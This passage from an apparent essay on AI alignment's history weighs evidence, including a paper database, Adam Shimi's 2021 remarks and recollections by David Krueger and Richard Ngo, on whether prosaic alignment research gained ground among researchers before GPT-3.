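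Riedel and Deibel's database also puts all technical research in one category, so a theorem about how an agent should make decisions counts the same as an experiment on a neural network. They wanted to add finer categories later, and somebody could still sort the papers by hand.

The result would depend heavily on which papers the database included. Riedel and Deibel excluded any paper that somebody would probably have written even without worrying about transformative AI. Decision theory for AGI easily passes this test, since few people without that worry need it. Much prosaic work looks like ordinary machine learning, so it is harder to tell whether it passes. One commenter noticed that the database included a paper on making image classifiers more robust, with co-authors from DeepMind, but left out another from the same year by the same lead author. The omitted paper had four times as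 many citations but no DeepMind co-authors. Riedel replied that, under a consistent rule, most papers like these should probably be removed.

Formal publications have the opposite bias, because theorists often wrote for forums instead of conferences. Riedel and Deibel also collected some forum posts, but called their selection "very haphazard".

The totals by year don't show a surge after GPT-3 among the safety organisations:

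| Technical safety papers in the database | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| From organisations with a safety focus | 73 | 50 |
| From everyone else | 19 | 32 |
| Total | 92 | 82 |

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* offers no firm explanation for the drop from 73 to 50. The pandemic may have reduced research, or the organisations may not yet have reported their newest papers. The middle row, which is the total minus the first row, rose by two-thirds, which would make sense if more people outside the established organisations were taking an interest. But Riedel and Deibel didn't search systematically for the papers in that row, and many papers from 2020 would have been in preparation before GPT-3.

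### What Adam Shimi said in 2021

The most direct statement about prosaic alignment's standing came from researcher Adam Shimi in late 2021, in a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's pessimism. Shimi said that only Yudkowsky and some core MIRI people believed prosaic alignment was impossible. Every other researcher Shimi knew, including Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI, thought it was possible, though perhaps very hard.

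Shimi was annoyed when writing this, and later added a note asking readers to treat it as impressions and frustrations. Others in the discussion objected to several parts.

Two of them pointed out that Yudkowsky hadn't called prosaic alignment impossible. He thought people would almost certainly fail to achieve it in time. A researcher can think something is possible and still give it a 2% chance, so nearly everyone could have agreed with Shimi's "possible, even if potentially very hard" while disagreeing completely about whether prosaic alignment was a good bet.

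Another commenter thought "one-sided" was too strong a description of the debate, given how people end up in the field. By the same standard, the commenter argued, the debate about whether alignment is a problem at all would be one-sided, because 95% of machine-learning researchers supposedly thought it wasn't a problem or would be easy for them to solve. Somebody else replied that 39% of respondents to a 2016 survey had called it an important problem. Shimi answered that most machine-learning researchers had barely considered the question, whereas alignment researchers on both sides had thought about prosaic alignment for a long time. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address selection, since people who think prosaic alignment is hopeless are unlikely to take jobs doing it.

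The commenter who thought prosaic alignment was doomed also said that Yudkowsky considered some experiments on neural networks among the most useful things anybody could do, and that he placed much of his hope in understanding what goes on inside AI systems. A count of people running experiments would therefore overstate support for Christiano's position, since some of them might agree with Yudkowsky.

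Shimi's remark is also about 2021. When asked who counted as a prosaic researcher, Shimi mentioned regular contributors to the Alignment Forum and people at EleutherAI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Redwood, CHAI and FHI. EleutherAI, Anthropic and Redwood did not exist when OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper. If prosaic researchers were a majority in late 2021 with these groups included, they might have had a much smaller majority, or none, two years earlier.

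Shimi thought MIRI's views had more credibility in public than in discussions between researchers, because MIRI had founded the field. One participant in the same discussion had mentored three people who wanted to work on alignment but believed they needed advanced mathematics to contribute. If such beliefs were common, MIRI's approach could have kept its prestige among newcomers after most established researchers had turned to something else. Somebody judging the field from its forums could then have underestimated the standing of prosaic alignment.

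### David Krueger's surge

David Krueger, the machine-learning researcher who wrote the long report on existential risk with Critch, recalled in 2026 that research based on current approaches to AI gained "slow and steady ground" for a few years, then surged in popularity from 2020. Language models had made the problem obvious and the solutions commercially valuable. GPT-3 seemed capable of many things, but getting it to do them took skill.

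This fits the late history better than Shimi's remark does, but Krueger is mostly describing how the wider machine-learning profession became interested in alignment. He recalls a period when students wanted to work on the subject and their professors told them it was a waste of time, and says he had that conversation half a dozen times at every AI conference he went to. A surge of interest in that profession could make prosaic alignment far more common even if no one already in the field changed their mind.

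For example, suppose that 80 people work on alignment and 40 of them do prosaic work. Then 100 machine-learning researchers join, all of whom do prosaic work. The share rises from 50% to:

(40 + 100) / (80 + 100) ≈ 78%

Someone who compared the field before and after the surge would wrongly conclude that opinion had changed dramatically. Prosaic alignment could therefore have had plenty of support among alignment researchers in 2019 even if Krueger's account is right. He was well placed to notice the change in the profession, because he had done early work on learning from human feedback and became a professor shortly after the surge began. But he was writing six years later, when the importance of language models was clear, and that makes 2020 look like a more obvious turning point than it may have seemed then.

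### Richard Ngo's partial shift

In *What just happened?* (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo dates a "partial paradigm shift" towards practical and empirical work much earlier, to around OpenAI's founding at the end of 2015, and credits Christiano's writing as the main intellectual influence. By 2018, according to Ngo, there were three similar proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people, and alignment researchers discussed Christiano's iterated amplification far more than the other two.

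Ngo uses the word "partial" because he thinks Christiano never established a research strategy that could hold its ground against people who just wanted to build more powerful AI. He isn't referring to the share of researchers who accepted Christiano's approach, and he gives no estimate of it.

Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls that Jan Leike, then on the safety team, argued in a 2019 presentation to colleagues that AGI might be about six years away, for reasons similar to Amodei's case for scaling. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody else there sympathised except co-founder Shane Legg. (Ngo adds that Leike was right to expect faster progress than most people did, but wrong about the date.) He recalls that the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed it would need some kind of body, at least in a simulated world.

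Yet DeepMind's safety researchers were already doing prosaic work. Ngo, Leike and a colleague spent part of 2019 using human demonstrations and feedback to train characters in game-like environments to follow instructions in ordinary language. They were aligning systems built with the machine learning of the day, though hardly anyone at DeepMind expected it to reach AGI soon by scaling up. So if asked whether they supported prosaic alignment, they could have said yes because of their work or no because of their colleagues' forecasts.

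Ngo has reasons to make the early shift sound important. He blames it in his essay for helping AI companies race ahead in the name of safety, and he now favours agent foundations. He also regrets some of his own choices, including how readily he trusted OpenAI's leaders. These views and regrets are more likely to affect his judgement of Christiano than his memory of a presentation at DeepMind, because that memory doesn't particularly help his case.

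Shah, Shimi, Krueger and Ngo commented on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, and Shah also advised Bensinger on the wording of the May survey. They knew one another and read the same essays, so their agreement that practical work was growing before GPT-3 is weaker evidence than it would be from people who had never met.

Researchers might not have meant the same thing by "prosaic alignment". Ngo thinks that Christiano meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but that readers could easily take the phrase to mean alignment by prosaic methods. Somebody who wanted to align an ordinary neural network using a new mathematical theory of agents would be working on prosaic alignment in the first sense but not the second.
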